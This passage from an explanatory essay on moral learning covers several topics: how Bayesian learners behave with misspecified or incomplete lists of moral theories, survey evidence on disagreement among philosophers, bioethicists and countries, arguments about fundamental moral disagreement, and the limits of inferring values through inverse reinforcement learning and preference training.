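Learners that consider different lists of theories can become certain of different theories. Suppose another learner also considers theory V, on which the chance of condemnation is 0.9 for type A and 0.4 for type B. V is false too, but its divergence on the first mix is only 0.018, so this learner becomes certain of V. Giving V a prior of one in a million would delay this by only about 280 cases. The learners that never considered V have in effect given it a prior of zero, and they stay certain of D. Two learners whose lists have no theory in common cannot agree on a theory, since each ends up certain of one that the other has never considered.

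A learner with the wrong account of how people judge can reject the true moral theory even when it is among the hypotheses. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) contains an example that fits this situation. Suppose utilitarianism is true and two thirds of people condemn a certain act. The learner expects 10 per cent to condemn it if utilitarianism is true and 90 per cent if the duty-based theory is true. Two thirds is much closer to 90 per cent than to 10 per cent, so the learner becomes certain of the duty-based theory.

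### Theories that are equally wrong

Berk also showed that when several hypotheses tie for closest, the learner's credences need not settle. Suppose exactly half of people condemn an act, so that each judgement is like the toss of a fair coin. One theory puts the chance of condemnation at 1/4 and the other at 3/4. Every condemnation triples the odds on the second theory, and every non-condemnation divides them by three. The odds are therefore 3 raised to the power of the number of condemnations minus the number of non-condemnations.

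That difference averages zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of judgements. After 10,000 judgements it is typically about 100, and the learner's credence has only a 4 per cent chance of lying between 0.01 and 0.99. The learner is almost certain of one theory or the other nearly all the time, but it never stops switching between them.

Learners that see the same judgements switch which theory they favour at about the same time, so their credences usually differ little. If they have separate samples of 10,000 judgements, there is a 46 per cent chance that they will be almost certain of opposite theories, and this chance approaches one half as the samples grow. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proves the general result that when two false hypotheses fit equally well, the credence in each tends to 1 with probability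 one half and to 0 otherwise, rather than settling at 0.5.

Biologists ran into this problem when using Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees from large data sets. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, attribute the resulting implausibly high probabilities to competition between equally wrong models. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, document similar overconfidence in economics and neuroscience, and report that a moderate change in the data can easily shift nearly all the probability to another model.

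Exact ties are presumably rare in ethics, but near ties behave the same way until the sample is very large. If half the cases in the earlier example are of type A, D is slightly closer to the truth than U. After 1,000 randomly chosen cases, a learner who started at even odds still has about a 19 per cent chance of being more than 99 per cent sure of U.

Huggins and Miller's remedy is to draw many new data sets at random from the original one, compute the posterior for each and average the results. Suppose 5,050 of 10,000 people condemn the act in the coin example. Ordinary updating makes the learner practically certain of the theory that predicts 3/4. Averaging over random samples of 1,000 gives that theory a credence of about 0.62. Two learners with separate data sets would then usually have fairly similar credences. When one of the theories is true, averaging makes the learner slightly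 more cautious than necessary.

### Slower updating

Another remedy is to make the learner respond less to each piece of evidence. Generalised Bayesian updating raises every likelihood to a power, called the learning rate, which is usually below 1. At a rate of 0.4, 100 cases move the odds as far as 40 would under Bayes' rule.

Grünwald and van Ommen show why this can help. They generated data in which about half the points lay exactly on a flat line and the rest were scattered around it, while every hypothesis assumed equal scatter everywhere. The flat line was the hypothesis closest to the truth and had a substantial prior, but as the sample grew, Bayes' rule put most of the credence on needlessly complicated curves that predicted badly. This could happen because a blend of bad hypotheses predicted the data better than the best single hypothesis. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the learning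 rate by testing how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict each new observation. In one version of the experiment it chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well, though learning takes longer at a lower rate.

For a moral learner with a short list of theories, a lower learning rate would delay overconfidence but not prevent it. Bervoets and colleagues prove that when one hypothesis is closest to the truth, generalised updating leads to the same certainty as Bayes' rule. The learner would still become certain of D on the first mix of cases and of U on the second.

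They recommend a different rule:

new credence = (1 − γ) × old credence + γ × the credence Bayes' rule would give

The weight γ shrinks as evidence accumulates, but slowly enough that the learner never stops learning. Under this rule, the learner's predictions approach those of the best blend of its hypotheses. In the coin example, an equal blend of 1/4 and 3/4 predicts exactly one half, so learners with separate samples would both settle on a credence of 0.5 in each theory, from any priors that give both theories nonzero credence. In the case-mix example, the learners would still disagree, but less, with credence in D settling at about 0.89 on the first mix and 0.17 on the second, instead of 1 and 0.

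The slower rule does not always bring a learner closer to the truth than Bayes' rule does. In the example where utilitarianism is true and two thirds of people condemn the act, the slower rule leaves the learner with a credence of 7/24, or 0.29, in utilitarianism, compared with zero under Bayes' rule. But if the learner had correctly expected most people to condemn the act under utilitarianism, but put the share at 90 per cent instead of two thirds, Bayes' rule would have led it to certainty in utilitarianism, and the slower rule only to a credence of 0.71.

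The resulting numbers are also probably not credences in the theories. A learner that settles on 0.5 and 0.5 in the coin example has found that an equal blend predicts well, which is not evidence that each theory has an even chance of being true. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit for a related method, which weights each hypothesis by the share of the data it describes best. A learner using that method generally cannot calculate the new weights from just the old ones and the latest observation. Two moral learners that converged on such weights would agree about how to predict people's judgements, but could still have no view about which theory is true.

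However, weights that stay spread out are a useful warning. Bervoets and colleagues note that if the hypotheses all make different predictions and the slower rule does not converge on one of them, the list must be misspecified.

### A catch-all hypothesis

A learner could guard against an incomplete list of theories by adding the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed such a catch-all in 1970. It makes the list complete by definition, but to update its credence in the catch-all, the learner needs to know how probable the evidence would be if some unspecified theory were true. Vallinder reports the objection that this requires assigning a probability to a claim the learner does not understand.

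The result depends heavily on the likelihood assigned to the catch-all. Suppose two learners observe the same 100 cases from the first mix, in which people condemn 72 of the 80 type A acts and 4 of the 20 type B acts. The first learner assumes that under the catch-all, every pair of condemnation rates for the two types is equally probable, so the evidence favours the catch-all over D by about 15 to 1. The second assumes that under the catch-all, each judgement is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the same evidence favours D by about 360 billion to 1. The catch-all is only the hypothesis that some other theory is true, which implies neither assumption.

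The first learner is better off because it has discovered that its theories are inadequate. But the catch-all hypothesis implies no moral verdicts, so the learner cannot use this discovery to decide how to act. Two learners could both become certain that none of their theories is true and still have no moral theory to agree on.

### Discovering new theories

The remaining remedy is to think of a better theory, which is a case of awareness growth. Vallinder argues that even reverse Bayesianism, which only requires preserving the ratios between old credences, may be too strict here. He uses an example from Orri Stefánsson and Katie Steele. A man's partner says she is working late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they were planning a surprise party for him. It seems reasonable for him to reduce his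 credence in an affair by a larger proportion than his credence that his partner is overworked, but reverse Bayesianism forbids this. Likewise, a new moral theory might explain the judgements that had supported D, and so take credence mostly from D and little from U.

Vallinder thinks awareness growth is especially important in ethics because of reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made standard. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for general principles that would explain them, and revises both until they fit together. People often have to invent these principles along the way, so they cannot have started with credences in them. Vallinder suggests modelling this in two steps. The learner first adds the new principle without changing its credences in particular judgements, and then reconsiders those judgements in light of the principle.

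This process puts few limits on where a learner ends up. On Vallinder's account, a learner can be in reflective equilibrium with its credence split evenly among ten very different theories. He suggests that some moral disagreement may arise because people draw different conclusions from the same discoveries. Rawls described a more demanding version in which people consider every feasible moral conception and every reasonable argument for it. All learners would then have the same list of conceptions, but none could be sure the list was complete.

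The effects of this freedom need not last, though. Suppose two learners that are certain of D discover the true theory, and one gives it a credence of 0.01 and the other 0.5. If they keep seeing the first mix of cases and agree on what the theory predicts, the first learner will reach 0.99 after about 140 further cases and the second after about 70. Different reactions to a discovery therefore cause lasting disagreement mainly when learners discover different theories, keep discovering new ones, or still don't have the true theory among their hypotheses.

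### Whether the closest theory is morally close

If the true theory is never added to the list, learners with the same list may at least agree on the closest theory, but which theory is closest depends on the measure. Jewson explains that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is very sensitive to events that a hypothesis gives almost no probability. Suppose 95 per cent of people condemn an act, and one theory predicts 99.9 per cent while another predicts 80. The first theory is off by about 5 percentage points and the second by 15. But the first has a divergence of 0.148 and the second only 0.094, because the first predicts that one person in a thousand won't condemn the act, when the actual figure is one in twenty. A learner using Bayes' rule will become certain of the second theory, whereas one that minimised total variation distance would choose the first. Both methods would have found the true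 theory if it had been on the list.

All of these measures compare a hypothesis with people's judgements, which may be mistaken. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the closest hypothesis is useful for some purposes and not for others. In their regression problem, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence also gives the best predictions by squared error. There is no obvious reason to expect a similar link between predicting condemnation and acting rightly.

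In the case-mix example, the winning theories are almost equally close to the truth, with divergences of 0.067 for D on the first mix and 0.074 for U on the second. But a learner that follows D refuses to break promises even when doing so would harm nobody, while one that follows U is willing to harm one person to help several others. According to the true theory, the first learner is too scrupulous and the second does serious wrong.

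The designers of a learner could try to correct for this by giving more weight to cases where more is at stake. However, how much is at stake is itself a moral question. A utilitarian might weight cases by the well-being they involve, and a Kantian by the seriousness of the duties. Since the weights can decide which theory is closest, each might find that the evidence supports their own theory.

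## How far human moral teachers disagree, and why the disagreement lasts

A moral learner's teachers may include utilitarians, Kantians and people who follow no theory. They disagree to different degrees about which moral theory is true and about whether a particular act is wrong.

### Philosophers on moral theories

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) compare two surveys they ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. The 2009 survey had 931 respondents from 99 departments. The 2020 survey had 1,785, or 23 per cent of those invited. Both covered deontology (duty-based theories), consequentialism and virtue ethics (which starts from the character of a good person). The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each.

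| | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 25.9 | 23.6 | 18.2 |
| 2020, comparable departments, 2009 counting rules | 22.5 | 21.3 | 18.2 |
| 2020, all respondents, one theory only | 19.7 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| 2020, all respondents, one or more theories | 32.1 | 30.6 | 37.0 |

Support for virtue ethics did not change between the 2009 and 2020 surveys when comparable departments were counted under the 2009 rules. Its apparent doubling comes from changes in the sample and the counting. The 2020 survey covered many more departments and made it easier to endorse several theories at once, which about 15 per cent of respondents did. Its main results also leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough, whereas the 2009 figures count them under "other".

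Among philosophers who answered both surveys, consequentialism fell from 29.4 to 23.7 per cent and deontology from 22.8 to 20.8, while virtue ethics rose from 16.0 to 18.7. More of them also gave some other answer in 2020, which lowers every theory's share. PhilPapers therefore calculates a "swing", the change in a theory's share relative to the average share of all three. Consequentialism lost 4.0 points and virtue ethics gained 4.4, which are large swings, since most among the same people were under 2 points. The three theories were closer together in 2020 than they had been eleven years earlier.

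These percentages combine people who accept a theory with people who only lean towards it, so they don't measure credences. The same totals could come from a profession whose members are firmly committed to rival theories or from one whose members all have credences close to one third in each theory.

Two later surveys of ethicists, with 364 and 48 respondents, also found no consensus on a moral theory, although virtue ethics had a clear lead in the smaller one. Samuel Reis-Dennis notes in a commentary listed by PhilArchive that deontology is now the least accepted of the major approaches among American bioethicists.

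### Ethicists on particular acts

The same two surveys of ethicists found far more agreement about particular acts and laws. The larger one recruited philosophers through two popular philosophy blogs, and the smaller one invited ethicists from a random selection of American universities and colleges. In the larger survey, 91 per cent of respondents who took a side thought abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester. In the smaller survey, 98 per cent thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone thought chattel slavery immoral. The surveys covered about 100 issues, and opinion was evenly balanced on only a minority of them, such as keeping animals in zoos and the legality of abortion in the third trimester.

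Bourget and Chalmers's respondents were less united, partly because the percentages are shares of all respondents, including those who gave other answers. About 82 per cent considered first-trimester abortion permissible, and 75 per cent considered capital punishment impermissible. But 48 per cent thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 45 per cent favoured vegetarianism or veganism. On the footbridge case, 56 per cent said one ought not to push the man, and 22 per cent said one ought to.

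Bioethicists also agree on some questions and divide on others. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 of them in the United States. Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compared those results with their own survey of 200 authors and editors from bioethics journals. In the first group, 87 per cent considered abortion permissible, as did 77.5 per cent of the second. In the second group, 95 per cent agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse beneficial treatment, but 35 per cent agreed that children with gender dysphoria should be allowed puberty blockers, while 33.5 per cent disagreed and the rest could not say.

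Bioethicists can also agree on a conclusion for different reasons. In Pierson and colleagues' survey, nearly all thought blindness was a disadvantage, but 59 per cent thought it would be one even in a justly designed society, and 40 per cent thought it was one only because society is unjust.

Ethicists may agree on particular acts partly because of who becomes an ethicist. In the two surveys of ethicists, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, leaving too few conservatives to show how much of the agreement comes from shared politics. Agreement among ethicists with different moral theories could count against this explanation if they reached their verdicts by separate routes, but they may have started with the verdicts and found theories to fit them. *Bioethicists Today* also reports that bioethicists are more likely than the American public to accept abortion and less likely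 to accept paying organ donors. A learner taught by bioethicists would therefore receive different evidence from one taught by the public, even if members of each group mostly agreed with one another.

### Comparisons between countries

The largest cross-cultural comparison is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Website visitors from 233 countries and territories saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. They made about 40 million decisions. Overall, they strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

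Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the strength of these and other preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin American countries and countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. The participants were volunteers and disproportionately young men, so the figures do not represent whole national populations.

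In 2020, Awad and other colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged trolley cases. In every country, more people approved of diverting the trolley with a switch than of pushing the man off the footbridge, but the proportion who approved of each varied widely. In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues studied 27,502 people in 45 countries and found that people in all three of the Moral Machine's country clusters were less willing to accept a sacrifice if it required physical force against the victim.

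These results resemble the case where two learners agree about which theory a judgement favours but not about how strongly. Learners taught in different countries could agree that age and numbers matter but still disagree about whether a car should spare one child or two elderly people.

### What would have to change for teachers to agree

Whether further evidence would end a moral disagreement depends on its cause. If people disagree because their factual beliefs differ, evidence about the facts should reduce the disagreement. Suppose two people both think abortion is wrong with probability 0.9 if a fetus has a soul and 0.1 if it doesn't. One has a credence of 0.8 that a fetus has a soul and the other 0.1, so their credences that abortion is wrong are 0.74 and 0.18. If they could find out whether fetuses have souls, the gap would disappear.

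Religious belief is associated with large differences in moral views. Among Räsänen and colleagues' respondents, 60.5 per cent of theists but 10 per cent of atheists disagreed that abortion is permissible. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75 and 3.7 per cent. This doesn't show that belief in God caused the moral views, since both may come from the same upbringing. Even if it did cause them, nobody knows how to settle whether God exists to everyone's satisfaction.

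Bias is another possible cause. Bourget and Chalmers's survey varied the order of its questions. Among philosophers who would not push the man off the footbridge and who took a side on the switch case, 67 per cent of those who saw the footbridge question first said one ought to divert the trolley, compared with 84 per cent of those who saw it second. Varying the order and averaging the answers would reduce this bias, but adding more trolley cases in the same order would not correct it. Order effects probably explain little moral disagreement, however. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests.

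People may also start with different intuitions. Shared evidence can overcome this difference in priors, but perhaps not if people also use their intuitions to decide which evidence to trust. Time alone does not seem to bring philosophers' intuitions together. Among those who took both surveys, support for diverting the trolley fell from 74.8 to 67.4 per cent, and opposition rose from 6.2 to 10.7 per cent.

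People with the same values may weigh them differently. Pierson and colleagues asked bioethicists how many chimpanzee deaths, up to 1,000, it would be acceptable to cause to prevent one expected human death. The median answer was 14. Suppose one person would accept 10 deaths and another 100. If an experiment will kill 5 chimpanzees for each human life it saves, both will approve of it, and at 200 both will object. At 50 they will disagree, and further facts about the experiment's effects cannot settle the disagreement. They would need evidence about how much a chimpanzee's life matters, and most of that evidence consists of further moral judgements.

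### Upbringing as copying

On all of these explanations, people respond to what they take to be evidence, even if badly. In *Choose*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that most people instead acquire their morality as children, by copying the adults around them. Copying is useful for learning local customs, but many people then treat what they copied as universal moral truth.

Hanson's main argument is that people give more weight to what they hear first. Suppose a child with a credence of 0.5 that eating pork is wrong hears ten elders condemn it, and each condemnation doubles the odds. The child's credence rises to 0.999. Years later, the same person learns that ten equally trustworthy elders elsewhere approve of eating pork. If each approval halves the odds, a Bayesian learner returns to 0.5, whichever group it heard first. Hanson observes that real people seldom return to such uncertainty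 when they learn about other cultures.

He also argues that if moral change were rational updating, it would look roughly like a random walk, which it usually doesn't. A Bayesian learner cannot expect its credence in a claim to rise, because if it expected tomorrow's evidence to favour the claim, it would already have raised its credence today. This argument is weaker than the one about order, because the learner's expectation averages over every theory it considers possible, but only one is true. In the white-lie example, the evidence pushed both learners towards the true theory, although neither could have predicted this with certainty. A long trend in moral opinion could therefore come from learning as well as from copying.

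Hanson sees four options for someone who accepts his account. They can limit their moral claims to their own culture, admit that they did not reach their moral beliefs by Bayesian reasoning, become very uncertain about moral truth, or explain why they and their friends are exceptions. One reader objected that cultures have also disagreed about science, yet nobody concludes that modern science is as doubtful as ancient science. The analogy is useful but incomplete, since moral intuitions are much harder to check than scientific predictions. Another reader suggested that morals are goals, not beliefs, so Bayes' rule would not apply to them.

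If Hanson is right, arguments and evidence will end few moral disputes, because they did not produce people's moral opinions. Opinions would converge if children in different places began copying the same people. That could happen through migration, conquest or television, whether or not the views they copied were true.

### Whether some disagreement is fundamental

In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan (2019) defines a fundamental moral disagreement as one that would persist even if everyone involved were rational, willing to respond to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Many philosophers think such disagreements would refute moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

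In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that some actual moral disagreements are probably fundamental. They looked for "defusing" explanations, such as ignorance, bias or poor reasoning, which would suggest that a disagreement would disappear under better conditions. If no such explanation is plausible, they thought, we should expect the disagreement to survive even under those conditions.

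Doris and Plakias take one example from research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour in the United States. White men from the South were more likely than those from the North to approve of violence in response to an insult. Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his honour. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but the regions did not differ in this way when the applicant had been convicted of theft. Doris and Plakias saw no sign that southerners were less informed or less rational than northerners.

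Their other main example is closer to the dispute between utilitarianism and a duty-based theory. American and Chinese participants read about officials who could prevent a deadly riot by convicting an innocent man. The Americans were more likely to think convicting him would be wrong.

Realists can look for factual disagreements behind these cases. Southerners may think that a man who ignores an insult will be attacked again, and the two groups in the riot case may have had different beliefs about whether the deception would work. Realists can also reply that the people involved share the same basic values but apply them differently. The dissertation *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) rejects one version of this reply. Nobody has observed fully informed and perfectly rational people, so both sides have to extrapolate from actual people.

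Hassan describes further replies by the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith points out that people firmly agree on many moral questions, that argument helped to resolve some past disputes, and that some causes of present disputes would not affect rational people. Hassan adds that an isolated fundamental disagreement, such as whether to give 20 or 30 per cent of one's salary to charity, would not threaten realism. The survey results on particular acts therefore help the realist somewhat, although agreement among real ethicists does not guarantee that ideal ones would agree.

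A realist can also deny that fundamental disagreement would refute realism, a position Hassan attributes to Sarah McGrath. The case of the truster and the sceptic gives this position some support, because both reason correctly from the same judgements and may still disagree permanently, even if one of their theories is true. Inferring from lasting disagreement that there is no moral truth would require a further premise, such as that full information and good reasoning always lead to a single answer. Most philosophers reject the general version of that premise. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 70 per cent thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 per cent thought they cannot.

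The sceptical argument may also fail by its own standard. Sampson objects in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that the argument's premises are controversial among philosophers. This objection is strongest against the claim that nobody can know anything controversial, and weaker against Doris and Plakias, who predict whether people would converge.

### Consensus through a mediator

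People who disagree about morality can sometimes reach agreement within minutes. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) tested this at two live events in different countries, with 3,288 and 582 participants. Each participant rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable a controversial action was in each of four scenarios, including one about abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. They also rated their confidence in each answer. They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a shared rating or record that they couldn't. Finally, they gave new individual ratings.

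Opinions were polarized at the start, with 34 to 56 per cent of participants choosing 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Groups with a wider range of ratings were less likely to agree. Navajas and colleagues found that, for a given range, groups agreed more often when the middle rating was about halfway between the other two. A group with ratings of 0, 5 and 10 therefore tended to agree more often than one with 0, 9 and 10. If majority pressure produced consensus, the second group should have agreed more easily, because two people could have outvoted the third.

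Groups were also more likely to reach consensus when the person in the middle was confident, and generally when the people at the extremes were not. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with moderate opinions "confident grays". Such a person may be quite sure that an action is moderately acceptable, so their rating of 5 is not a credence of 0.5. In the abortion scenario, 29 per cent of the participants who gave a rating of 5 rated their confidence at 8 or higher.

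The middle member's initial rating also had the most influence on the group's answer, and its influence grew with that person's confidence. In groups that reached consensus, each extreme member's final rating moved towards the other extreme's initial rating. This hardly happened in groups that failed to agree. Navajas and colleagues conclude that the person in the middle acted as a mediator. But they didn't assign confidence at random, so confident moderates may have helped for some other reason, such as listening better.

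The rating a group settled on depended largely on its middle member's starting rating. For example, a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3, so a consensus near 9 makes its average opinion more extreme. Across all the debates, opinions became more moderate in 42.5 per cent and more extreme in 41.1 per cent. Nothing in these results suggests that the groups were discovering how acceptable the actions really were. If they had been, groups discussing the same scenario should have moved towards the same rating wherever they started.

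## What a learner can infer about morality from its teachers

A learner can discover exactly what its teachers believe about morality and still be wrong about morality, whether or not the teachers agree. Suppose everyone in an isolated town thinks slavery is permissible. After enough conversations, a learner could predict the townspeople's verdicts perfectly, and each new verdict would confirm that it had understood them, but this would not make slavery permissible. To infer the moral truth from the town's beliefs, the learner needs an assumption about how the two are related, which is what the truster and the sceptic disagreed about.

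Working out what teachers value is harder than predicting what they will say or do. A learner needs to know those values to extend the teachers' views to situations they have never faced, or to notice when the teachers have made a mistake by their own standards.

### Inferring values from behaviour

A reward function gives a number to everything that can happen, according to how good it is from an agent's standpoint. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

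Inferring people's preferences from their choices can work well in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action could earn more. A less trivial example is a pair of reward functions for a doctor. The first gives 10 points when a patient recovers. The second does the same, but also gives 4 points for reaching a diagnosis and takes them back when the case closes, whatever the outcome. Any given course of treatment earns the same total under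 both, so a doctor who maximises one also maximises the other. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This yields a single answer, but it may not describe what the doctor cares about.

This ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to do what the doctor would do in the same circumstances, because the same treatment is best under every candidate reward function.

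### Separating a teacher's values from their mistakes

Ng and Russell's method assumes that the teacher behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without assuming anything about the teacher's rationality. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the person's values into actions and includes all their biases and lapses.

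Suppose a man has promised to visit a sick friend every Sunday but goes only about half the time. The natural interpretation is that he values the visits and is sometimes lazy. But at least three other interpretations fit everything he does:

- He is fully rational. Each thing he does has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and his planner picks the highest reward. He skips visits exactly when he values skipping them.
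- He is perfectly perverse. Each thing he does has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and his planner picks the lowest reward.
- He is indifferent. He values nothing, and his planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he valued.

A duty-based theory and its consequentialist counterpart at least give the same verdicts, but here a learner that wanted to help the man would support whatever he does on the first interpretation and try to stop it on the second. Further observation cannot show which interpretation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner can already predict everything he does. Asking him what he values doesn't help either if his answer is just one more action to interpret.

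A learner cannot rule out the three strange interpretations as contrived, because they are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an interpretation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the values and the planner. Any such program also determines the man's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The strange interpretations add very little to that behaviour program. The rational one, for example, adds only an instruction to reward whatever he does and a rule to pick the highest reward.

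The natural interpretation must specify when the man is lazy and by how much, along with all his other biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking of an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of someone's values and mistakes would have to include such details. In the opposite interpretation, the man dislikes visiting his friend and usually acts against his own values. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so a preference for simplicity gives the two interpretations nearly equal credence.

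These results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the natural interpretation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that in ordinary languages the natural interpretation is more complex than the strange ones, and they support this with informal arguments. The mirror-image result holds without this conjecture, and it is enough to show that a learner cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

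Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", such as that people usually try to get what they value. They compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. But the agreement is incomplete. In a study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Two learners that took their assumptions from different cultures could therefore watch the same teacher and infer different values. Even a learner that inferred the teacher's values accurately would not know whether those values were morally correct.

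### What each kind of evidence leaves open

If a learner knows how its teacher makes mistakes, the remaining ambiguity depends on the kind of evidence it has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out, for several kinds of data, what a learner still would not know after seeing an unlimited amount.

| What the learner observes | What remains open |
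|---|---|
| The behaviour of a perfectly rational agent | Any change in values that leaves the same acts best |
| Behaviour with random errors, which are rarer when they cost more | Bonuses that later cancel out, and how an act's value is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | The scale of the values, and in some settings everything except their order and signs |
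| Comparisons with random errors, which are rarer when the difference is larger | Only the value of things that cannot happen |

A teacher who makes errors can be more informative than one who doesn't. In the standard model of such errors, a teacher chooses the better of two options 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1 unit and 88 per cent of the time if it is better by 2. A learner can therefore infer from the error rate how much better the teacher thinks that option is. An error-free teacher would choose the better option every time in both cases.

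A learner can infer from a teacher's choices how large a moral difference the teacher sees between two options only if it knows how error-prone the teacher is. An attentive teacher who sees a small difference and a distracted teacher who sees a large one may both choose the better option 73 per cent of the time. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

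Values that fit perfectly in one setting can also fail in another. Suppose a teacher approves of an operation that half of patients survive, and the learner correctly infers that its average value is 2 units. Survival could be worth 10 and death −6, or survival 104 and death −100. In a hospital where only 40 per cent survive, the first pair of values makes the operation worth 0.4 and the second makes it worth −18.4, so a learner with the first pair would recommend the operation and a learner with the second would oppose it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds of an act's outcomes change, data from the old setting may place no limit on the act's value in the new one.

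Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing a teacher act on the same values in sufficiently different environments removes much of the ambiguity, provided that the teacher's errors follow the assumed pattern. A learner that also saw the teacher's decisions in the second hospital could tell the two pairs of values apart.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this problem from an agent's values to its beliefs about the world. A teacher who rejects the operation may value survival less than others do, or may think the operation fails more often. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for experts whose behaviour only roughly fits the assumed model. If a reward function close to the expert's own explains the behaviour, the inferred values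 will work about as well in new settings as the expert's own conduct would. Teachers therefore need not be perfectly predictable, but the learner still has to assume that they roughly pursue what they value.

Evidence can sometimes also show that a learner's assumption about its teacher's mistakes is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention, who drove over two patches of ice about equally often. Inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited attention, found no reward function that could explain this. The best one predicted that the driver would hit the first patch and largely avoid the second. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds, because the experiment considered only a few possible kinds of mistake. But the experiment does show that evidence can distinguish between plausible kinds.

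*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses tasks where the values are already known to learn how behaviour relates to values, so it doesn't have to assume a planner. A moral learner has no such tasks, for much the same reason that nobody can calibrate moral intuitions.

### How preference training merges conflicting teachers

Most developers of language models do not infer values from everyday behaviour. They show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. A program then gives each response a score, chosen so that the differences between scores best predict people's choices:

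probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce responses with high scores. The method treats everyone's choices as if they came from one person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user".

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people's preferences conflict, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each of the others. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often.

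Suppose people are advising someone whose friend has been shoplifting. The options are to keep quiet (A), talk to the friend (B) or call the police (C). Sixty per cent rank them A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep quiet | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: talk to the friend | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
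| C: call the police | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The model learns to recommend talking to the friend (B), although most people would rather keep quiet (A). B wins because everyone prefers it to C. If the developers had asked people to compare only A and B, A would have won by 60 per cent to 40.

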